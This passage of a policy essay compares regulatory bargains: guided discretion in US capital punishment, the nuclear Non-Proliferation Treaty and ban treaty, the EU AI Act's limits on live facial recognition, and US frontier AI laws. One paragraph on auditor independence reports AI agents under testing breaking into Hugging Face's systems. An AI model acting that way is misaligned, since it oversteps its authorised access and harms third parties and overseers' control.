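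Those older reforms changed how executions looked and cost states little to maintain. Guided discretion changed the work of prosecutors, defence lawyers and courts much more, but it did so gradually. *Gregg* could reassure the public and judges immediately, but well into the 1980s many states, particularly in the South, capped defence lawyers' pay, and trials remained short and cheap. The Supreme Court did not start overturning death sentences because of inadequate defence lawyers until 2000. By then states had more than 3,000 death-row prisoners to house and defend, and they could not easily abandon procedures that the Constitution now required.

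This timing explains how the Steikers could be largely right in 1995 and still not foresee the decline. It also means that a supporter of the death penalty could try to keep the reassurance while cutting the cost. Congress tried this in 1996, when it restricted federal appeals and offered states a faster process if they provided lawyers for condemned prisoners' later appeals in state courts. States began paying for more lawyers, partly hoping to qualify, but by 2012 none had received the faster process.

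## Nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The main treaty on nuclear weapons sets different rules for different countries, whereas guided discretion applied to every American state that wanted a death penalty. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), signed in 1968 and in force since 1970, most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, while five that already had them promise only to negotiate about giving them up. Critics say this makes those five arsenals respectable, and defenders reply that many more countries would have nuclear weapons without the treaty.

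### Two classes of country

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, and Russia later took the Soviet Union's place. The table follows the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

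| Subject | The five | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Spread (Articles I and II) | Must not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others to make them | Must not make or receive them |
| Inspection (Article III) | No duty to accept it | Must accept it for all their nuclear material |
| Civilian use (Article IV) | Have a right to it | Have the same right, and a claim to help with it |
| Disarmament (Article VI) | Must negotiate in good faith | Must negotiate in good faith |
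| Amendments (Article VIII) | Each can block one | Only those on the inspection agency's board can block one |

The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and keep it out of weapons programmes. They check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories.

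Article VI is the abolitionists' part of the bargain. It commits all parties to negotiate on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. But the treaty, like Canning's resolutions on slavery, sets no date for abolition, and it does not limit how many weapons the five nuclear-weapon states may build in the meantime.

### Recognition or permission

Foley, in *Tragedy and Potential*, complains that the treaty locks in "a two-tier system of nuclear privilege". Even people who want disarmament often read the treaty as permission for five states to have nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), for example, criticises those states for resisting serious talks, yet describes them as the only countries "permitted" to possess nuclear weapons.

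The usual reply is that defining some countries as nuclear-weapon states doesn't give them a right to the weapons. Article IX defines the five nuclear-weapon states only "for the purposes of this Treaty", because they have different obligations from the other parties. The treaty mentions rights to civilian nuclear energy, to form nuclear-free regions and to withdraw, but no right to nuclear weapons. In the preamble, the parties state the aim of eliminating all existing stockpiles.

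International law mostly forbids a state only what it has agreed not to do, as Chesterman (2021) explains in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*. The five nuclear-weapon states are therefore free to keep their weapons, as are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT. In von Wright's terms, this freedom is a weak permission, and the NPT did not create it.

The reply is right about the wording, but the treaty still benefits the five nuclear-weapon states. More than 180 countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and no amendment can take away the status of any of the five without that state's consent. No country has promised not to interfere with their arsenals, so this falls short of the strong permission that Grotius described for soldiers. It is closer to a closed market, where the existing firms don't need a right to trade because their potential competitors have agreed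 to stay out.

The International Court of Justice heard both readings in the 1990s, when the UN General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some governments drew the inference that abolitionists fear. They argued that the NPT had accepted possession by the five nuclear-weapon states, and that accepting possession meant recognising that the weapons might sometimes be used.

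In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice found no law that specifically authorised the threat or use of nuclear weapons and none that completely banned it. The Court treated agreements like the NPT as signs that a ban on use might come later. It held, by the president's casting vote after a 7–7 tie, that use would generally violate humanitarian law, but it could not decide whether use would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake. The judges unanimously held that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, which is more than Article VI literally requires.

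This partly supports the defenders' reading. But the opinion was advisory, the court was asked about the use of nuclear weapons and not their possession, and the exception for a state's survival covers the situation nuclear powers say they are preparing for.

The treaty's extension in 1995 is better evidence for the critics. The NPT had a term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties could extend it for a fixed period or for ever. In 1995 they made it permanent. Until then, countries without the bomb could have offered the five nuclear powers short renewals in exchange for progress on disarmament, much as Parliament had to renew Dolben's Act every year until 1799. Afterwards they could only complain or leave. The threat to let the treaty lapse was never very strong, however, because a country that carried it out would also have freed its neighbours to arm.

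Supporters of the extension point out that it made Article VI permanent too. Many governments have since insisted that extending the treaty indefinitely did not mean the five could keep their weapons indefinitely. The first draft at the 2026 review conference included this principle, but the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists it among the passages that negotiators later removed or weakened.

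### A ban without the nuclear powers

NPT review conferences work by consensus, so any of the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty can block a commitment it dislikes. According to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a group of countries that campaigned on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war had high hopes for the 2015 conference. When it failed, they turned to the General Assembly, where a majority could call negotiations without the nuclear powers. According to UNODA, 122 countries voted in July 2017 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, with one against and one abstention. The treaty took effect in January 2021.

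Parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. No country gets an exemption because of when it first tested one. A nuclear-armed country can join if it gives up its weapons and accepts verification, but the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* notes that the parties have not yet chosen who would verify the disarmament.

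Supporters think the ban changes what people regard as acceptable. Reaching Critical Will's *Nuclear weapon ban* points out that biological and chemical weapons were already comprehensively banned, which left nuclear weapons as the exception among weapons of mass destruction. At the ban's first review conference, which opened on 30 November 2026, Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said that "there is no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability". allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that the ban had 75 parties and 26 more signatories by then, together a majority of the world's countries.

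On the day of the 2017 vote to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the United States, Britain and France said that they would never join and that such a ban could not eliminate a single nuclear weapon. So far it has not eliminated any, since none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined and a treaty binds only the countries that join it.

The ban obliges its parties to help victims of nuclear tests and clean up contaminated land, but its effect on the arsenals depends on shaming the states that own them. Its parties cannot make a warhead less valuable to its owner, as refusing to recognize conquests made conquered land less valuable after 1928. They can refuse to host or help build nuclear weapons, but few of them had been doing either. The ban would matter much more if America's allies joined, since several of them host American bombs.

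### Fewer warheads, and fewer nuclear powers than people feared

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT took effect in 1970 and about 70,300 at the peak in 1986. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count of 12,241 for January 2025, with 90 per cent of them held by the United States and Russia. That total is 83 per cent below the peak. In November 2026 the General Assembly's president put the total at more than 12,000 and expected it to grow.

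These figures give little support to either side. Article VI did not stop the total from nearly doubling in sixteen years. But the total kept falling long after the 1995 extension, which is hard to explain if the extension had made the five nuclear-weapon states comfortable with their arsenals. The end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow probably explain most of the fall. Chesterman cites the IAEA's own history, which calls the agency "essentially irrelevant" to the Cold War arms race.

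The NPT's defenders have a stronger case on the number of nuclear powers. In March 1963, when there were four, President Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine: the five the treaty recognizes, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which joined the NPT and then left it. South Africa built nuclear weapons, destroyed them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory and joined as countries without nuclear weapons, the only status the 1967 cut-off allowed them.

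Kennedy's guess is weak evidence of how many countries would have nuclear weapons without the treaty. He had a reason to be gloomy because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and American promises to defend Germany and Japan gave both countries less need for a bomb. Still, the treaty's possible benefit is large. Nine nuclear powers make 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, and twenty would make 190. If every pair were equally dangerous and the treaty explained the whole difference, it would do net harm only if it made the nuclear age more than five times as long. The real ratio could be much smaller because most pairs are not enemies. But for the critics to be right, the treaty would still have to prolong the nuclear age by a long time to outweigh even part of this benefit.

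They also need a reason to think the five would have disarmed sooner without the treaty. More nuclear-armed neighbours would probably have made the five less willing to disarm.

### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The immediate dispute was about Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked in February. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the Americans insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected that sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned attacks on its nuclear sites.

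Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should stop focusing on regional quarrels. But abolitionists would have gained little even if the conference had adopted its final draft. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept that draft, and by then the five nuclear-weapon states had worked together to strip out specific commitments. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, writes that they removed every passage committing them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The remaining text called for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions".

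The draft contained one useful procedural reform, which failed with the rest of the text. The five nuclear-weapon states would have had to discuss their national reports with the other parties in person at the next conference, in 2031.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia offered to respect the limits for another year, but the two countries have not agreed on a replacement, leaving both without any agreed limit for the first time since 1972. Kimball adds that no nuclear-armed countries are negotiating reductions with one another.

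If arms control had been making nuclear weapons acceptable, its collapse ought to help the movement to abolish them. Less than a year has passed since the collapse, which is too short for a proper test, but the early signs suggest the opposite. China is building up its forces, France has announced an expansion, and the United States has threatened to resume testing. After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear-weapon states that they could not assume other countries would keep their promises if the five ignored Article VI. If she is right, the bargain could fail to bring disarmament and end with more countries having nuclear weapons.

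### An agency for AI

Several people have proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, outlined one in 2021. It would set safety standards, share information about rogue systems and coordinate the response to emergencies. It would also enforce two "red lines", against weapons that choose targets without meaningful human control and AI systems that might escape human control.

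Chesterman chose the IAEA as a model partly because of how it won support. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada had proposed giving an international body exclusive control of atomic energy, from raw materials to power stations, and the Soviet Union refused. The IAEA, which governments created later, offered countries without the bomb access to civilian technology and assured the nuclear powers that they would keep their military advantage, at least for the time being. Chesterman wants a similar deal between the countries that lead in AI and those that want to use it.

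He copies the NPT's exchange of technology for restraint, but not its division of countries into two classes. His red lines would apply to everyone, and he calls recognition as a nuclear power one of the most blatant privileges that international law grants to military strength. Governments founded the IAEA eleven years before they wrote that privilege into Article IX of the NPT. They could therefore copy its inspection system for AI without copying the treaty's list of five recognized nuclear powers.

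Chesterman's second red line is the harder part. He expected countries to agree only on the principle of human control, and to review periodically whether research needed limits. Until they set limits, the leading countries could keep building more capable systems, just as the five nuclear-weapon states could keep building warheads while Article VI remained a promise to negotiate.

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict how developers deployed the result. Its inspectors would go first to the most advanced developers, reversing the NPT's arrangement, which lets the five nuclear-weapon states refuse inspection. Proposed treaties to prohibit superintelligence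 would go further and forbid anyone to build it. But governments could still recreate the nuclear bargain with a single clause exempting models trained before a certain date.

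## Live facial recognition in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public but exempts three purposes, much as the NPT bans nuclear weapons for most countries but exempts five. The Act came into force in August 2024, and this ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act also bans a few other uses of AI, sets conditions for a larger group of "high-risk" uses, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Campaigners wanted a facial recognition ban without exceptions, because they feared that governments would use the exceptions to make the practice legal.

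A facial recognition system turns the image of a face into a set of measurements and compares them with stored measurements. A phone that unlocks by face compares one face with its owner's. A live police system measures the face of everyone who walks past a camera and compares it with a watchlist. Suppose police scan 100,000 people at a railway station for one missing child, and the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000 (an invented rate). They would get about ten false alarms and at best one correct match.

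### What Article 5 forbids

The ban is in Article 5(1)(h), and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that it applies only if four conditions are met. The system must identify people at a distance, without their active involvement. It must work in real time, though police can't escape the ban by adding a short delay. The place must be open to the public, which includes a privately owned stadium. Police or someone acting for them must be using the system to deal with crime or threats to public security.

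A government may allow police to use such a system for three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find or identify someone suspected of a crime on the Act's list of serious offences, if the country's maximum sentence for it is at least four years in prison

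The ban is complete in each country until that country passes its own law allowing exceptions. The law must specify which of these exceptions the country adopts, for which crimes, and who will approve each use.

Even under such a law, police need prior approval from a court or an independent authority for each use of the system. In urgent cases they can start without it but must request it within 24 hours. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and limit the search to the time, place and people strictly necessary. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

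The Act forbids the practice but lets governments license it. It therefore does not itself give any police force permission, weak or strong, and any strong permission has to come from national law.

The ban does not cover police use of the same software on recorded footage. The Act classes such searches as "high-risk" and requires that they be authorised and targeted, but it does not confine them to the three purposes. *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog, has the subtitle "Much ado about nothing?"

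### How the full ban was lost

The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, already had exceptions for missing people, terrorism and suspects in major crimes. In December 2022 the member states' governments agreed on a weaker position, although Germany and reportedly Austria objected. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted instead for a full ban.

The Parliament could not make that law without the governments. By November its negotiators were seriously considering accepting limited live use by police in exchange for concessions elsewhere in the Act, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The two sides reached a deal in December after three days of talks, and the Parliament passed the final text in March 2024.

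The legal scholar Asress Gikay, in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*, argued against a complete ban in 2023. The case against a ban is easiest to make for kidnapping. If the parents of an abducted child give police her photograph, a complete ban would stop them from using software to look for her on the station cameras, though officers could still search the same pictures by eye. A campaigner for a ban could answer that somebody has to install the system before any child goes missing, and that police who have it will want to use it for other things.

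### The charge of legalisation

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, warned from the start that the Act could become a blueprint for mass surveillance. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) calls the final text a step towards legalising live facial recognition in public, which no EU country had explicitly allowed before. Amnesty International said after the December deal that the EU had "in effect greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance". It also argued that no safeguards could prevent the harm, citing its research in New York, Hyderabad and the occupied Palestinian territories. Those places are outside the EU, so the research supports the claim that the technology is dangerous better than it supports the claim that Article 5's safeguards will fail.

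EDRi also saw some good in the Act. It pointed out that any country could extend the ban, and that the Act establishes the principle that some uses of AI must be banned altogether, which industry had resisted.

Defenders of the exceptions reply that police were already using or testing the technology, so the Act narrowed what they could do. An earlier EDRi guide, *Remote biometric identification*, partly supports this. It reported in January 2023 that police, public authorities or companies had used such systems in most EU countries, but that count is not limited to police or to live systems. Equinet's *Facial recognition technology*, which summarises a 2019 paper by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes live use by police as sparse, with several forces running tests. So the Act did have some police use to narrow, but live facial recognition was not yet an established practice.

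The older law is harder to characterise. An EU directive on police data already allowed police to use biometric data to identify people only when strictly necessary and authorised by law. It had no general ban on live recognition, and regulators took little action against police who used it. The large fines went to companies such as Clearview AI, which had collected images of faces from the internet. On this record, the Act looks much stricter than the older law.

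Yet the old law may have held police back because it was vague. Biometric Update's *Europol report highlights FRT’s role in policing as civil rights concerns intensify* reports that Germany's data protection authorities said in September 2024 that such a deep intrusion needed a specific legal basis. Italy's authority, the Garante, had objected to the Italian police's live system in 2021 for the same reason. If the authorities were right, most police forces lacked even weak permission to use live recognition, and its doubtful legality gave cautious police chiefs a reason to avoid it. The Act made the ban explicit, but it also set out for every interior ministry what a lawful power would have to contain.

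### Could the Act override stricter national laws?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also worried that harmonisation might force countries to give up stricter rules they already had on facial recognition. The EU often harmonises, replacing different national rules with a single one, so that companies can sell the same product in every member state.

The final Act mostly removes this danger for police use, because a country can refuse all three exceptions or pass a tighter law. The Act's legal basis also helps. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban on police use rests on the EU's power over data protection, while most of the other bans rest on its power over the internal market. The danger is more serious for private users such as shops, because a company selling them cameras could complain that a stricter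 national rule obstructs trade. EDRi still thinks countries could extend the ban to private users.

### Germany and Italy use the exceptions

EDRi's claim that no EU country explicitly allowed live facial recognition was out of date within two and a half years. Germany, which had objected in 2022 when other governments weakened the ban, passed a law on 25 September 2026 allowing its federal police to use the technology. The Bundestag had approved the law in July, but without the required absolute majority, so it had to vote again. ZDFheute's *Die Bundespolizei darf jetzt KI und Gesichtserkennung nutzen* reports that the second vote was 322 to 134, with 118 abstentions.

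Germany's federal police, who guard railway stations and airports, may now compare faces in real time to avert an urgent danger to somebody's life, or to the existence or security of the country or one of its states. During the debate, supporters gave the example of an abducted child. Other parts of the law let software look for suspicious movements, such as somebody drawing a knife.

Italy's government approved a first version of its decree on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 4 August, and the decree came into force around the start of October. It allows live identification to prevent a specific, serious threat, such as a terrorist attack, or to look for missing people. Italian accounts disagree about who must approve its use. Gli Stati Generali's *Approvato il decreto legge sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) says that a prosecutor and then a judge must approve it, but that in emergencies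 police may tell the prosecutor orally and must get confirmation within 24 hours. Fanpage.it's *Riconoscimento facciale per la Polizia, ok dal cdm alle nuove regole sull’IA* mentions only the prosecutor. This matters because the prosecutor directs the investigation, while the judge is independent of it.

The table compares both laws, as the press describes them, with what the Act would let a country allow.

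| Purpose | AI Act | Germany (federal police) | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding victims and missing people | Allowed | Only if a life is in urgent danger | Allowed for missing people |
| Preventing threats | Imminent threat to life or safety, or terrorism | Urgent danger to a life or to the state's security | Specific, serious threat |
| Finding suspects in serious crimes | Allowed for listed crimes | Not among the reported purposes | Not among the reported purposes |

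Both countries seem to have left out the exception that police could use most often, the search for suspects. Germany's law refers to dangers to the security of the state, which the Act does not list, so in practice such a danger would presumably have to involve terrorism or a threat to people. Both laws are narrower than they could have been, but each explicitly gives police the power to use live facial recognition.

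EDRi feared this result, but the Act may not have caused it. German governments had been trying to reform their 1994 police law since at least 2021, and a change of government in 2025 produced a coalition that could do it. EDRi's concern fits the Italian case better, because the Italian government presented its decree as a way of applying the AI Act. It answered critics by promising to comply with EU rules, in effect using the Act's ban to reassure them about what the decree would permit.

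The laws may also spread. Alexander Throm, the Christian Democrats' home affairs spokesman, said he was convinced that Germany's states would model their own police laws on the new powers, according to taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*. Clara Bünger of the Left Party said blanket surveillance would become normal.

### What the ban stopped in Italy

Italy's first version would also have let police store biometric data from everyone who passed the cameras in sensitive places, such as stadiums and demonstrations, for seven days. After a riot, they could have searched it for suspects. The government said it was only applying the usual time limit for security footage. The opposition replied that someone has to watch a video, while a computer can use biometric data to identify people automatically.

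The dispute was about whether this counted as live recognition, because police would have collected the measurements continuously but searched them later. The Garante said the plan conflicted with the AI Act, according to Biometric Update's *Italy's government, DPA argue over legality of face biometrics retention plan*. A Commission spokesperson repeated that the Act prohibits live facial recognition in public but would not say, without studying the plan, whether it broke the ban.

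The government then changed the decree. Cameras at public events may record faces for seven days, but police may not scan the crowd. They may run the software on the recordings only after a crime, to check whether a particular suspect was there. They must build a temporary database for each search and delete it afterwards, and they may not collect faces from the internet.

The ban was only one reason for these changes. Opposition parties protested outside the prime minister's office, and Forza Italia, a party in the governing coalition, also wanted tighter rules. But because of Article 5, the objectors had a specific law to quote and the Commission had a reason to comment on Italian policing at all. Under the old rules, the Garante would have had to argue about what was strictly necessary.

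### Recordings, secrecy and unfinished safeguards

In March 2025, a few weeks after the Act's ban on live facial recognition took effect, Hungary's parliament outlawed Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes, so using live recognition for this would break Article 5. Article 5 does not cover identifying marchers from recordings, although this gives them the same reason to stay at home.

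FRA published a study of seven countries, including Germany, Italy and Hungary, on 30 September 2026. It surveyed about 1,000 people at events and in public places. Sánchez Solís (2026), in *La UE alerta de la poca transparencia y regulación*, reports that 29 per cent said they might decide not to join a demonstration if they knew such systems were in use. The sample is small and the question was about intentions, but the result points to a harm that judges can't remove by approving searches carefully, because people who don't know whether a camera is scanning them may stay away even if it isn't.

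FRA also found that some governments had not yet created the necessary legal rules or supervisory authorities, and that it was often unclear which techniques police were using. FRA says police in a growing number of EU countries use or are considering remote identification. It wants the safeguards in place before police begin, because its research showed "how quickly measures framed as exceptional can start to feel routine".

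Some safeguards are late. In 2026 the EU postponed the deadline for developers of high-risk systems, including police biometrics, to December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission has not yet published the template for the fundamental rights assessment that police must complete before a live search. The German and Italian laws are too new for anyone to know how often judges or other authorities will refuse a request.

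Britain is a rough comparison, since it has left the EU and has no equivalent of Article 5. In April 2026 the High Court in London ruled that the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition did not breach human rights law. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics demand holds firm across core and emerging use cases*, a minister said that record investment would make the technology available to police across England and Wales. A British force can plan to use live recognition as an ordinary part of policing, while an Italian one must get approval for each search and delete the database afterwards. London's police were testing the technology before the EU wrote its ban, so the Act can't explain the whole difference.

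## What current law accepts about frontier AI

Under the EU AI Act, police may not use live facial recognition on a crowd until a national law allows it, but a company may train a frontier model unless a law forbids it. Neither the EU nor the three American states with frontier AI laws (California, New York and Illinois) has forbidden such training. Companies had been training these models for years before legislators regulated them, so in von Wright's terms they began with a weak permission. They still had to obey general law, and people injured by their carelessness could sue, but they didn't need official approval for a training run.

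*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says that "the question is not whether frontier AI will be regulated, but how". An abolitionist would also ask whether anyone should build the models at all. The paper compares broad principles with specific rules and recommends starting with principles under close supervision, partly because developers know more about safety practices than regulators do. The American states have relied even more on developers' knowledge by letting each company write most of its own rules.

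### Removing a model from the European market

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents (Article 55). The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will (Article 52). This can happen during training, but the developer can continue without waiting for an answer.

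The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). It can also tell the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (Article 93). So the Commission can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it cannot stop the developer from training the model or selling it elsewhere. The power is also too new for its refusal rate to be informative.

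### New York drops its prohibition

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of the three state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives its main thresholds as 10²⁶ operations to train the model and $500 million in annual revenue for the developer. A developer above both must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. It must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death. The law also protects whistleblowers (Governor of California, 2025). It doesn't prohibit the release of any model, however dangerous.

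New York's legislature voted for a stricter rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as RAISE, would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's autonomous crimes. The bill counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, but not training or testing, so a company could have trained a dangerous model but not used it in its own work. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation, or to impose a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

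According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that replaced the whole article. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment removed the prohibition on deployment. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mostly follows California's law.

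Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can help an amateur make a nerve agent, and the company can't prevent this. Under the 2025 text, the attorney general could have gone to court to block the model's release. Under the amended text, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment and may not mislead anyone about the danger. The state can fine the company for breaking its own framework if that framework rules out the release, but if the framework allows it, the amended Act gives the state no way to prevent it.

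Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The table gives the rules for large developers. Its Illinois row relies partly on the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | Threshold | Maximum penalty | Developer's internal use | Power to stop a release |
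|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | 3% of turnover or €15m | Duties centre on models put on the market | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, $500m revenue | $1m per violation | Regular risk summaries to the state | None |
| RAISE as passed, 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, $100m of computing | $10m, then $30m | Covered by the prohibition | Court order |
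| RAISE as amended, 2026 | 10²⁶ operations, $500m revenue | $1m, then $3m | Regular risk summaries to the state | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations, $500m revenue | $1m, then $3m | Regular risk summaries to the state | None |

For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European penalty is $600 million, while California's is $1 million per violation.

### A filing that officials cannot refuse

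From January 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. This rule covers training, which the 2025 prohibition did not. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The requirement resembles prior approval, but neither text gives officials a ground for rejecting a complete statement. A company that fails to file can be charged $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

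If officials must accept every company that completes the form, then by von Wright's test the statute implies that those companies may train frontier models, which is awkward for the legislators. The fee also makes the regulator's budget depend on the industry it supervises. Both effects are small so far, but a legislature that later wanted real licensing could turn the filing into an application by adding a safety test and a power to refuse.

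### Who checks the frameworks

SB 315 was the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Senate's text, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor can't fail a developer because the framework is too weak, but the report must assess the developer's internal controls.

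California has started with the auditors instead. CIO Dive describes two laws that the state's governor signed in September 2026. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The state must certify the first verification organisations by January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by SB 813's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney.

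The same article shows why independence will be difficult. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, investigated the attack using about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The model that helped with the analysis came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR's conclusions may be right, but an auditor that needs the developer's models to do its work has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if the law controls how the auditor is paid.

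The American death penalty suggests that auditors could still matter. Specialist defence lawyers made each death sentence slower and more expensive, although the Supreme Court had never meant to abolish the punishment. A profession of AI auditors could likewise find problems that legislators did not foresee. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the defence lawyers worked for the prisoners, while an AI developer chooses and pays its auditor.

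### The liability shield in SB 3444

A developer would have strong permission if following the rules protected it from lawsuits. New York and Illinois do not give that protection. Both texts state that their duties add to those in other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies, so a developer that has filed every report can still be sued for negligence.

Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have given developers that protection. Under it, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol. Grotius's rulers similarly gained impunity for their soldiers by publicly declaring war. The bill required more than a declaration, but it would have protected a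 developer that was merely careless.

It would also have treated developers most leniently in the worst accidents, since it would have shielded them from lawsuits only for harms above the threshold. If a developer's carelessness helped a terrorist carry out a chemical weapon attack, the victims could have sued if 99 people were seriously injured, but not if 100 were.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed SB 3444 and that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opposed it. An Anthropic official called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that it had gone to a Senate committee in February. The legislature later passed SB 315, which has no liability shield. The Daily Herald reports that both companies supported SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously.

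California may have come closer to such a shield. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026), a bill tracker's summary, says that SB 813 might protect developers from liability if their certified models caused harm. The summary seems to describe an earlier version of the bill, which would also have created a state AI commission. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the signed law simply as "Independent verification organizations". Certification could still help a developer informally, because a jury may find it hard to call a company careless after a state-approved organisation has passed its model.

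### What the new duties change

Critics can argue that these laws make the race to build frontier AI look normal. New York's legislature found that the major developers already used safety frameworks voluntarily as "an industry best practice", and then made them compulsory. Jochnick and Normand complained that governments wrote the laws of war around what armies already wanted to do, and the legislature comes close to admitting that it did the same for AI developers. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* suggests that regulators care less about how companies achieve safety than about whether they can show they considered the risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws amount to a national compliance standard in practice. Meeting such a standard can reassure a company's board even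 if it doesn't make the next model safe.

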